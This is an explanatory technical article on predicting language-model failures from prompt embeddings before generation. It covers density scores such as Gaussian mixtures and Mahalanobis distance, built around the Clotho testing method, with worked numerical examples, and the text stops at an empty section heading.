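# Predicting language model failures before generation with density models over input embeddings

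## What is being predicted, and from what?

Pre-generation failure prediction means estimating whether a large language model will get a prompt wrong, before the model has produced any of its answer. The estimate is based on the model's internal state. Before producing its first word, the model turns the whole prompt into long lists of numbers called vectors. Someone who has collected the vectors of prompts that the model handles correctly can check how common or rare a new prompt's vector is compared with those, and can treat a rare one as a warning.

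The practical motive comes from software testing, where there are usually too few people to check the answers. A firm that runs thousands of customer messages through one fixed instruction cannot check every reply, so it would like to start with the ones most likely to be wrong. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name for this purpose and tests it on eight tasks with three openly available models. Most rival methods are post-generation, which means they need the model's output. For instance, a method might sample ten answers and measure how much they disagree. Clotho's signal is pre-generation and requires the model to process the prompt only once.

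### From prompt to first token

When a model is given the prompt "Fix the spelling: The goverment resigned.", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. That row is the starting vector for the token's position in the prompt. In Gaperon, the modestly sized model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

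Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer of a decoder-only transformer (the GPT type of model) as making two additions to each token's vector. For the token at position i, the attention step first adds a weighted sum of information from positions 1 to i, with weights computed anew for each prompt. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, and the model adds the result to that vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

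After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by another matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the model draws the first output token from them. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process to get the next one.

Attention at position i covers only positions 1 to i, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt. In the example, the vector at "goverment" cannot contain anything about "resigned", which comes later. For this reason, *PreMaQ* (2026), which predicts the quality of generated code before generation, takes its vectors from the last position. In a chat model, the last token often belongs to a fixed ending attached to the user's prompt, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues,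 2026) lists these endings for several model families. Since the marker is the same for every prompt, any difference between two prompts' last vectors must come from the text before it.

In principle, a prompt's last-token state, a single vector, preserves the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that, under standard random initialisation and training, two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one. The paper also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same state. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting two vectors as the same was one millionth. Even so, a simple method may not be able to use these vectors to tell easy prompts from hard ones.

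*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained predictors on 500,000 chat prompts to forecast the average hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B's coming answer. A linear predictor that used only the last prompt vector accounted for 78% of the variation between prompts. A neural network reached 84% from the same vector and 88% from all of the prompt's vectors. On IFEval, a set of instruction-following prompts not used in training, it reached 54% from the last vector and 72% from all of them. A method that keeps only the last vector therefore loses some information about the coming answer, perhaps most on unfamiliar prompts.

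Here, "input embedding" means a hidden state that the model computes from the prompt alone, usually at the prompt's last token. Researchers can choose which layer to take it from, and Yoon and colleagues use one two-thirds of the way up the model. The term can be confusing because elsewhere it usually means a row of the lookup table, which is the same wherever the token occurs and carries no context.

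### What counts as a failure

Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Success is therefore a rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues define it as the probability that a sampled answer is correct, and estimate it in the obvious way:

estimated success rate = k / n, where k of n sampled answers are correct.

Clotho runs the model ten times on each input and labels the input as passing if more than five answers are correct, and as failing if five or fewer are. Yoon and colleagues chose tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as summing the odd numbers in a list or repairing broken JSON (a common data format).

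The label is noisy for prompts whose true success rate is near the threshold, and no predictor can predict that random variation. If a prompt's true success rate is 0.6, ten runs will give six or more correct answers only about 63% of the time, so more than a third of such prompts will be labeled "failing". At a true rate of 0.9, only about 0.2% will be.

Other rules would count different inputs as failures. Suppose four of ten answers are correct and the six wrong ones all differ. The input fails under Clotho's rule but passes under majority voting, which scores the most frequent answer, and under pass@10, which requires at least one correct answer among ten. A fourth rule, greedy decoding, scores the single answer the model produces when it always takes its most probable token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues report a success rate of 52.5% with greedy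 decoding and 58.3% with a majority vote over five answers.

Whether a prompt leads to failure also depends on both the model and the task. On Clotho's odd-number task, Gemma 2 9B passes 59% of the inputs, while Mistral 7B passes only 8% of the same inputs.

### Density, and how to grade a score

A density model is a fitted probability distribution that gives, for any vector, a measure of how common such vectors are in a reference set. Imagine that each input embedding were a single number, and that the numbers for passing inputs followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The height of the curve, the density, is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3. Vectors near 3 are thus about ninety times rarer among passing inputs than vectors near 0. The surprise score is the negative natural logarithm of the density:

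- at 0, −log(0.399) = 0.92
- at 3, −log(0.0044) = 5.42

A higher score means that the input looks less like the passing ones. It is not the probability of failure, because the curve is fitted only to passing inputs and contains no information about how many failing inputs lie at 3 or at 0.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and spread more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance from the centre in units of the spread in each direction. If passing inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, uncorrelated direction, a step of 3 units from the centre is a Mahalanobis distance of 3 along the first and 0.3 along the second. For a single bell-shaped cluster (a Gaussian), the surprise score equals a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so both measures rank inputs in the same order. In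 the one-number example, subtracting the constant 0.92 from the score of 5.42 leaves 4.5, which is half of 3 squared.

Researchers grade such a score by comparing it with what the model then does. Five invented prompts can illustrate the two usual measures.

| Prompt | Surprise score | Correct runs out of ten | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | passing |
| B | 2 | 7 | passing |
| C | 3 | 4 | failing |
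| D | 4 | 8 | passing |
| E | 6 | 1 | failing |

AUROC is the chance that a random failing input has a higher risk score than a random passing one, with ties counting as half. The two failing and three passing prompts here form six pairs. The failing prompt has the higher surprise in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC only compares pairs, it does not reflect how rare failures are. When nearly all inputs pass, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is fairly good.

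Rank correlation uses the success rates rather than the pass/fail line. Ranked from most to least likely to pass, the prompts are in the order A, B, C, D, E by surprise score and A, D, B, C, E by number of correct runs. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks and n is the number of prompts. The squared differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of prompts. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists and two are not, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures range from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orders are identical.

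Spearman's correlation can change when the AUROC does not. If the model had been right on D in six runs instead of eight, D would still be a passing input and the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but Spearman's correlation would rise to 0.9.

### Signals available before the first token

Density is one of several ways to predict failure from a prompt. The density method fits a distribution to the input embeddings of passing inputs and ranks new inputs by how rare they would be under it. Lugoloobi and colleagues use a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states with labels for both successes and failures. Another method uses the likelihood of the prompt text, which is the average log probability that the model assigns to the prompt's tokens. It requires no labels and reflects how predictable the wording is.

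That last quantity measures how predictable the text is. It is easy to confuse with density because both are log-likelihoods, but a list of random numbers is unpredictable as text whether or not the model can add it up.

### Where the idea came from

Scores of this kind began with image classifiers. A classifier can assign very high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's internal features to detect such images. They computed the mean feature vector of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix for all classes, which describes the features' spread in every direction. The score for a new image was the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a higher score meant a more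 familiar image.

In one test, the network had learned ten kinds of object, and the unusual inputs were photographs of house numbers. The classifier's confidence separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.90, and the plain Mahalanobis score did so with 0.94. Adding a small adjustment to each image and a weighted combination of several layers raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.99.

These results concern out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the reference data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on inputs that belong to a category the classifier has no label for. Any label the classifier gives such an input is wrong by definition. A language model, however, can write any answer, so it may still respond well to an unusual prompt.

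The idea of predicting errors from unusual inputs came from software engineering. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising compared to training data". They recorded the activations of a network's neurons for every training input, then estimated their density by centering a small bell-shaped curve on each record and averaging the curves (kernel density estimation). A new input's surprise score was the negative log of the density at its activations. Clotho, which Feldt and Yoo also worked on, later adopted the same formula.

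Kim and colleagues then sorted ordinary test images, both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, by surprise. The networks were less accurate on sets that included more of the surprising images. The score also picked out most images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. But for one attack on the digit classifier, the score from the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing, because the altered images scored as less surprising than the genuine ones. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) still listed the relation between surprise and natural errors as future work.

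Both lines of research used the training data as the reference. Yoon and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work for language models. Pre-training text is too vast and mixed to estimate a density over. Even if that were feasible, the density would measure the wrong thing, since a tester cares how the model performs on one particular task under one fixed instruction.

Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B illustrate the second reason. Input embeddings from the eight tasks formed tight, separate clusters, with an average cosine distance (a measure of the angle between vectors) of 0.03 within a task and 1.13 between tasks. A density over everything the model had read would presumably reflect mostly these differences between tasks, and would be of little use for predicting which of two spelling prompts is harder.

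Clotho therefore replaces the training data with a small reference set of labelled inputs from the task, and fits its density to the ones that pass. A "surprising" input is now one unlike those the model gets right, rather than one unlike its training data. Scoring a new input still requires no generated output. But unlike the older scores, Clotho requires running the model on every reference input, ten times each in its experiments, and a way to judge whether each answer is correct.

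## How does a density model turn a prompt into a failure score?

Clotho scores a new prompt using a hidden state from the model, a way to shorten that vector, and a distribution that describes the shortened vectors of inputs the model gets right. It also uses active learning, in which the current density model helps choose the inputs to label next. COINSE, the research group behind Clotho, says in a short post, *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (2025), that this makes choosing the reference set more efficient.

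### From hidden state to short vector

Yoon and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, around layer 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, after plotting Llama's last-token states for a spelling task and a bug-finding task. Passing and failing inputs overlapped in the early layers and began to separate in the middle ones. Both tasks were among the eight in the main evaluation, so the choice was not fully independent of the test, but a later comparison with shallower layers supported it.

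The vector at that layer has 4,096 numbers, which is too many for a density model built from a few hundred examples. A Gaussian's covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 55 in ten dimensions.

Clotho starts with ten dimensions and gets there by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each input's coordinates along the first ten directions become its new, shorter vector:

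h = Wᵀ(v − m)

Here v is the original hidden state, m is the average hidden state, and the columns of W are the directions kept. Below, h is the shortened vector.

PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, whether or not that variation is related to failure. Suppose that prompt length moves the vectors by ten units in one direction, while the feature that makes prompts hard moves them by one unit in another. PCA would rank the length direction first, and a tester who kept only one direction would lose the one related to difficulty.

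The useful directions also differ between tasks. Yoon and colleagues fitted PCA to passing spelling inputs and measured how well the resulting directions separated passing inputs from failing ones. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread inside them. The ratio was 0.736, but it fell to 0.314 when they projected the same inputs onto directions fitted to a news-classification task. For JSON repair, the ratio was only 0.101 even with directions fitted to that task.

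### The mixture and its surprise score

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the passing inputs as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, also called components:

p(h) = Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ)

The weight wₖ is the share of passing inputs that cluster k accounts for, so the weights add up to 1. The cluster's centre is μₖ and its covariance matrix is Sₖ. N is the height of the bell curve at h:

N(h; μ, S) = exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)ᵈ |S|), where D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

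D is the Mahalanobis distance from the cluster's centre, and d is the number of dimensions. The determinant |S| grows with the cluster's overall width. Clotho runs on scikit-learn and uses its "full" covariance setting, which gives every cluster its own general covariance matrix (scikit-learn documentation, *GaussianMixture*). One cluster can therefore be long and tilted while another is small and round.

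The failure score is the surprise:

surprise(h) = −log p(h)

Where one cluster contributes nearly all of the density, this is approximately

surprise(h) ≈ D²/2 + ½ log|S| − log w + (d/2) log 2π

The first term is the distance from the cluster's centre. The next two can raise the score even for an input exactly at a centre. The weight term adds 4.6 for a cluster with 1% of the passing inputs and 0.7 for one with half of them. If the two clusters have the same shape, an input at the centre of the small one scores the same as an input 2.8 standard units from the centre of the large one. In ten dimensions, doubling a cluster's spread in every direction also adds 6.9 to the score at its centre. The surprise score would therefore be higher for rare or varied inputs than for common, uniform ones, even if the language model were perfectly reliable on them.

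The last term depends on the number of dimensions, and the scale of the whole score depends on the fit. A surprise of 13 on one task therefore can't be compared with 13 on another. Clotho uses the scores only to rank inputs within a task.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and four passing inputs have hidden states at −1, 1, 9 and 11. They form two equal groups, one centered on 0 and the other on 10, each with variance 1.

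A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 5 and variance 26. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread inside the clusters and 25 from the squared distance between each cluster's centre and the overall mean. A two-part mixture instead has centres at 0 and 10, variance 1 in each, and weights of one half. The two models give these surprise scores:

| Input | Single Gaussian | Two-part mixture |
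|---|---|---|
| 0 (cluster centre) | 3.03 | 1.61 |
| 5 (empty midpoint) | 2.55 | 13.42 |
| 10 (cluster centre) | 3.03 | 1.61 |
| 13 (edge of a cluster) | 3.78 | 6.11 |
| 20 (far outside) | 6.87 | 51.61 |

The scores at 5 and 10 come from the formulas above:

- single Gaussian at 5: ½ log(2π × 26) = 2.55
- single Gaussian at 10: 2.55 + 25/(2 × 26) = 3.03
- mixture at 5: −log(0.0000014867) = 13.42
- mixture at 10: −log(½ × 0.399) = 1.61

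The single Gaussian gives its lowest score to an input at 5, even though no passing input lies near there. The mixture corrects this by giving that input a higher score. Both models give the input at 20 a high score, so testing only extreme inputs would not reveal the difference between them.

Yoon and colleagues chose a mixture because the prompts in some of their tasks formed several clusters. On the JSON task, a single-centre score marked most of one outlying cluster as likely to fail, although the model passed most of that cluster.

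### Fitting the clusters

If a tester knew which cluster each input belonged to, averaging would give the centres and covariances. If the tester knew the clusters, the formula for N would show which inputs belonged to which. At the start, neither is known. The usual way out, which scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* describes, is an algorithm called expectation-maximization. It begins with guessed clusters and alternates between two steps:

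1. For each input, compute the probability that it came from each cluster: rₖ(h) = wₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ) / p(h).
2. Recompute every cluster's weight, centre and covariance, counting each input in proportion to those probabilities.

If the inputs are at −1, 1, 9 and 11 and the centres start at 1 and 9, the first step assigns −1 and 1 to the left cluster and 9 and 11 to the right one, all with near certainty. The second step moves the centres to 0 and 10, where they stay. Clotho stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than 0.001, or after 500 rounds.

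The algorithm always converges, but sometimes to a solution that is better than nearby ones and not the best overall. Different starting guesses can therefore give different mixtures. Yoon and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

Having too few points per cluster causes more serious trouble. With four clusters for the same four inputs, each cluster could center on one input and shrink until its variance was zero and its density infinite. To prevent this, scikit-learn adds a small constant, one millionth by default, to each variance, but the scores would still be useless. An input at exactly 1 would score −4.6 (a density can exceed 1, so surprise can be negative), while an input at 1.1 would score about 4,995, compared with 2.2 under the two-part mixture.

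Clotho may come close to this limit on hard tasks. It starts with five clusters in ten dimensions, which requires 329 parameters: 65 for each cluster's centre and covariance, plus four free weights. If 500 labelled odd-number inputs passed at Mistral 7B's overall rate of 8%, Clotho would fit those parameters to about 40 vectors, or 400 numbers in total.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Yoon and colleagues start each task with ten correct examples that they wrote by hand, to imitate a developer who has tried an instruction on a few inputs. The bug-finding task was an exception, because they could not write ten inputs that the models handled reliably, however simple they made them. Clotho then repeats the following round:

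1. Adjust the number of dimensions and clusters.
2. Fit the mixture to the labelled inputs that passed.
3. Pick the five unlabelled inputs whose cluster membership is most uncertain.
4. Pick five more, one at a time, each as far as possible from everything labelled or picked so far.
5. Run the model on these ten inputs and label the results.

Going from ten labels to 500 takes 49 rounds. At ten runs per input, the 490 added inputs require 4,900 generated answers. The datasets supplied the correct answers in these experiments, but in ordinary use a person might have to judge the outputs.

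Step 3 measures uncertainty by the entropy of the membership probabilities:

entropy(h) = −Σₖ rₖ(h) log rₖ(h)

In the one-dimensional example, an input at 5 has a 50% probability of belonging to each cluster and an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two clusters. At 4.8, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy is 0.37. At 4, the entropy is 0.0005. Labelling high-entropy inputs helps locate the boundary between clusters.

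Entropy measures uncertainty about which cluster an input belongs to, and it can be low even when the outcome is unpredictable. The input at 20 has a surprise of 51.61, but its entropy is nearly zero because it is much closer to the right-hand cluster than to the left, so Step 3 would never choose it.

Clotho handles such cases in step 4. It finds the distance from each remaining input to the nearest input already labelled or picked, then picks the input with the greatest distance. Suppose the labelled inputs are at 0 and 10, and the candidates are at 14, 20 and 22. Their nearest distances are 4, 10 and 12, so Clotho picks 22. The candidate at 20 is now only 2 units from a picked input, while the one at 14 is still 4 units from its nearest, so Clotho picks 14 next. Updating the distances after every pick keeps the batch from filling with near-duplicates.

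Neither rule suits every task. On the spelling task, where the inputs form one continuous cloud, picking distant inputs mostly collected outliers. These tended to fail, and failing inputs add nothing to the density of passing ones. On the odd-number task, where the inputs form scattered clusters, picking distant inputs found outer clusters of passing inputs that the entropy rule and random sampling missed. Yoon and colleagues split each batch evenly because a tester does not know the layout in advance.

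Clotho favours boundaries and remote regions when it selects inputs to label, so the labelled inputs are not a random sample of the task. A cluster's weight in the density model is its share of the passing inputs in the reference set, which may differ from its share of the inputs the language model receives in use.

### Setting the number of dimensions and clusters

In each round, Clotho compares the current number of dimensions with ten more and ten fewer, with a minimum of five. Starting from ten, the options are 5, 10 and 20. It tests each option by three-fold cross-validation, which divides the reference set into three parts, fits on two and scores the other, repeating until each part has been scored. Clotho then picks the number of dimensions whose predicted likelihoods have the highest average rank correlation with the observed pass rates.

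Clotho leaves failing inputs out of the density fit but still uses them to choose the number of dimensions. Suppose the passing inputs look equally compact in 10 and in 20 dimensions, but failing inputs stand apart only in 20. The correlation would favour 20. The pass rates are also more detailed than the labels. An input with ten correct runs and one with six count equally in the fit, but in the correlation the first should rank above the second. Failing inputs also have an indirect effect through step 4 of the labelling loop, which measures distance from every labelled input, whether it passed or failed.

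The first few comparisons must be very noisy. Ten seed inputs split into three parts of three or four, and a rank correlation over three untied inputs can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Nearly all the seeds are also inputs that pass, so their pass rates differ little and are hard to rank. With 500 labels, each part has about 167 inputs.

For the number of clusters, Yoon and colleagues estimate how many are in active use. The estimate is the perplexity of the mixture weights:

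component perplexity = exp(−Σₖ wₖ log wₖ)

Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5. If one cluster has a weight of 0.9 and the other four have 0.025 each, the perplexity is about 1.6, so the mixture behaves almost as if it had one or two clusters. A perplexity close to the current number of clusters suggests that the mixture may have room for more, and a much lower one suggests that some clusters are barely used. The paper gives no numerical threshold for changing the number of clusters.

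A high perplexity is weak evidence that the data contain that many clusters. Scikit-learn's guide notes that expectation-maximization uses all the components it has. In one of the guide's examples, a five-component mixture fitted to two clusters divides them among all five components. To choose the number of components, the guide recommends using held-out data or a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also describes a Bayesian variant that can push the weights of unneeded components close to zero.

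### Simpler and related scores

Several other scores use the same kind of vector but assume the reference inputs are distributed differently. In the table, D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance defined above, K is a small bell curve, and hᵢ is the i-th of n reference vectors.

| Score | Formula | Assumed shape of the reference inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | −log((1/n) Σᵢ K(h − hᵢ)) | Any shape, if there are enough inputs to fill it in |
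| Gaussian mixture | −log Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ) | Several ellipses |
| Mahalanobis distance | D²(h; μ, S) | One ellipse |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | D²(h; μ, S) − D²(h; μ₀, S₀) | One ellipse for the task and one for a background |
| Cosine distance to the centroid | 1 − h·μ / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖) | One central direction, with length ignored |

Kernel density, the original surprise score of Kim and colleagues, makes the fewest assumptions, but it compares every new vector with every stored one. This became a problem when Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) worked with Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a driving video to a category such as road or vehicle. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, they replaced the stored vectors with a mean and covariance for each category and used Mahalanobis distance as the score. Once the covariance matrix has been inverted, each score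 takes five basic matrix operations, however large the reference set. Clotho's evaluation uses this score as a baseline. Kim and colleagues take the square root of D² and some others do not, but this doesn't change the ranking.

Because of this simplification, the Mahalanobis distance can be smaller at the midpoint between two clusters than at the centre of either one, as in the two-cluster example. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) explains that, apart from a constant, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the average squared distance from the new point to every reference point, scaled by the covariance. For reference inputs at −1, 1, 9 and 11, the average squared distance before scaling is 26 from the midpoint and 51 from the cluster centre at 10. The average from the cluster centre is larger because half of the reference inputs are in the other cluster.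 The paper proposes a local version of the distance for such cases, which is roughly the same as the ordinary distance when one of its settings is large.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) describes two multi-cluster scores that software testers had already tried on earlier neural networks. One was a Gaussian mixture. The other grouped the reference vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and computed a separate Mahalanobis distance within each group. Both give the midpoint in the example a higher score than the cluster centres. The k-means version gives every cluster centre a score of zero, whether the cluster holds half of the reference inputs or 1%, whereas the mixture adds a penalty for the small cluster.

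Even when the passing inputs do form one ellipse, a group of failing inputs can score as more ordinary than they do. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits a group's average squared distance into two parts:

average D² = (ν − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(S⁻¹C)

Here ν is the group's centre and C its covariance. The first part measures how far the group's centre has shifted from the reference centre. The second measures the group's spread, where "tr" means the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. In ten dimensions, the reference inputs average 10, because they have no shift and each dimension contributes 1. A failing group whose centre is 2 units away and whose standard deviation is half as large in every direction averages 4 + 10 × 0.25 = 6.5. Most of these inputs would probably rank as safer than a typical passing input, despite the shift. Saghir found this pattern in toxic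 and harmless texts, using features that summarise how hidden states change from layer to layer. A mixture would not solve the problem if the tight group lay where passing inputs are dense.

An input may also be far from the task's centre for reasons unrelated to the task, a weakness that relative Mahalanobis distance addresses. Suppose the task's inputs and general text are both centred at zero and vary along two uncorrelated directions. The task's inputs have variance 1 in both directions, while general text has variance 1 in the first and 25 in the second. Input P lies 4 units from zero along the first direction, and input Q lies 3 units from zero along the second.

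| Input | Distance from task, D² | Distance from background, D² | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Q | 9 | 0.36 | 8.64 |

Plain distance ranks P as more unusual than Q. But P is just as unusual among general texts, so its distance is no evidence that it came from outside the task. Q is unusual for the task but ordinary for general text. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced the subtraction for classifiers, to help detect inputs that come from a different source but closely resemble the reference data.

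Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the relative distance to summarisation and translation. For summarisation, they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC news articles and a background Gaussian, which Clotho doesn't use, to 10,000 examples of general web text. Half of D² is a vector's negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian, minus a constant. Half of the relative distance is therefore, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between the vector's likelihood under the background Gaussian and its likelihood under the task Gaussian. If the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the score becomes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, as in a linear classifier.

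Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the new vector and the average reference vector. It is 0 for a vector that points the same way as the average, even if that vector is ten times as long, and 1 for a vector at right angles to the average. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it does not adjust for directions in which the reference inputs naturally vary more. This may matter when the inputs all share one fixed instruction. Yoon and colleagues measured a small average distance within tasks, equivalent to an angle of about 13 degrees, so the score has to rank inputs by small differences in angle.

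Ignoring vector length can also help. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of feature vectors in image models varied so much that a Gaussian fit the vectors poorly. They divided each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian, which improved Mahalanobis scores across 44 models. Unlike cosine distance, this method still scales each direction separately.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) applied both cosine and Mahalanobis distance to decoder-only language models. The formulas don't specify which vector to use, but whether the score is available before generation depends on that vector. Ren and colleagues' input score needs no output because it averages the final hidden states of all the input tokens. They use an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input with one network and writes with another. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues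 (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, list Mahalanobis distance, its relative form and a version that applies PCA and then uses an outlier-resistant covariance estimate. For decoder models, however, they suggest averaging the hidden states of the generated tokens, so all three scores can be computed only after generation.

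## When does an unusual input mean a likely failure?

All of these scores are based on the idea that a model does worse on unfamiliar inputs. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that inputs unlike a network's training data are an important potential source of error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives much the same reason for flagging such inputs.

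A model can still answer an unfamiliar input correctly, however. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on photographs brightened by three increasing amounts. Its accuracy was 94% on the originals, then 80%, 55% and 38% as brightness increased. Discarding every image after the first brightness increase, because it no longer matched the training data, would throw away four correct answers for every wrong one.

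The paper's main experiment simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images, which was possible because the source of each image was known. The detector still missed many of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made errors on in-distribution images. Even when all the out-of-distribution images belonged to categories the classifier had no label for, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases.

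Guérin and colleagues concluded that a monitor should aim to detect the model's errors, and that its builder should drop reference examples the model gets wrong. Clotho excludes such examples by fitting its density only to passing inputs. But an input that differs from the passing ones may not resemble the failing ones, and the chance of failure depends on how the input compares with both groups.

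### From density to the chance of failure

Let π be the task's pass rate, p(h|pass) the density of passing inputs at the vector h, and p(h|fail) the density of failing inputs there. Among all the task's inputs, those that pass contribute π p(h|pass) to the density at h, and those that fail contribute (1 − π) p(h|fail). The chance of failure is the failing share of the total:

P(fail|h) = (1 − π) p(h|fail) / [(1 − π) p(h|fail) + π p(h|pass)]

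Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − π) p(h|fail) gives

P(fail|h) = 1 / (1 + [π/(1 − π)] · p(h|pass)/p(h|fail))

Suppose that vectors like h are half as common among passing inputs as among failing ones, so the last ratio is 0.5. Such an input has a 96% chance of failure at Mistral 7B's 8% pass rate on the odd-number task, but a 21% chance at Gemma 2 9B's 88% pass rate on the spelling task. The pass rate changes the probability of failure, but it is the same for every input in a task, so it doesn't affect how the inputs rank by that probability.

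The correct order therefore depends only on the ratio of the two densities. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for out-of-distribution inputs using the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics. Applied to failures, the lemma says that among tests that raise false alarms on the same share of passing inputs, the one based on the ratio catches the most failures. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots failures caught against false alarms, so no other score based on the same vectors can have a higher AUROC than the ratio.

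The surprise score uses p(h|pass) and ignores p(h|fail). It still ranks inputs correctly if the ratio p(h|pass)/p(h|fail) rises whenever p(h|pass) rises. The simplest case is when failing inputs are spread evenly over the embedding space, which makes p(h|fail) constant. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) points out that a density cut-off is optimal under that assumption, but can perform arbitrarily badly when the inputs to be caught are far from evenly spread and overlap with the normal ones.

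### Rare but easy inputs

A hypothetical task has 1,000 inputs, whose vectors fall into three regions of equal size, so each region's share of the passing inputs can stand in for the density there.

| Region | Passing | Failing | Failure rate | Share of passing inputs | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 29% | 71% | 0.34 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 2.64 |
| C | 150 | 100 | 40% | 21% | 1.54 |

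A tester who has time to check 50 outputs and starts with the highest surprise scores would check all of region B and find no failures. Checking 50 inputs picked at random would find about 15 failures, and checking 50 from region C would find about 20. Over the whole set, the surprise score has an AUROC of 0.51, while ranking by failure rate gives 0.58.

Region B might hold prompts in an uncommon format that the model handles perfectly. Bayes' rule shows why they score so high. The passing density equals p(h) P(pass|h) / π, where p(h) is the density of all the task's inputs, so

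surprise(h) = −log p(h) − log P(pass|h) + log π

The first term measures how rare the input is, and the second measures how hard it is. Rarity contributes 3.00 and difficulty 0 for region B, compared with 1.39 and 0.51 for region C. The last term subtracts 0.36 from both regions' totals. Ranking by surprise works well when a task's rare inputs also tend to be its hard ones, and badly when differences in rarity outweigh differences in difficulty.

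A tester could remove the rarity term by estimating p(h) from unlabelled inputs and subtracting it. Scott and Blanchard worked out the theory of this approach for novelty detection. In the notation used here, their key equation is

p(h) / p(h|pass) = π + (1 − π) · p(h|fail)/p(h|pass)

The left side needs only passing examples and an unlabelled pool, and it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio on the right. In the example, dividing all inputs by passing inputs gives 1.4 for A, 1 for B and 1.67 for C, which ranks them correctly. Relative Mahalanobis distance makes a similar subtraction, but uses general text as the background instead of the task's own inputs.

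Clotho already computes a vector for every input in its pool, so this correction would need no further runs of the language model. But it would need a representative sample of passing inputs, which Clotho's selection rules don't provide. The correction is also unreliable when failures are very rare, because the two densities are almost identical and estimation error determines the ranking. Scott and Blanchard suggest mixing a few evenly scattered artificial points into the unlabelled pool. The method then ranks inputs by ordinary density if the pool contains no failures, while a large number of failures would outweigh the artificial points.

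### Failures on one side

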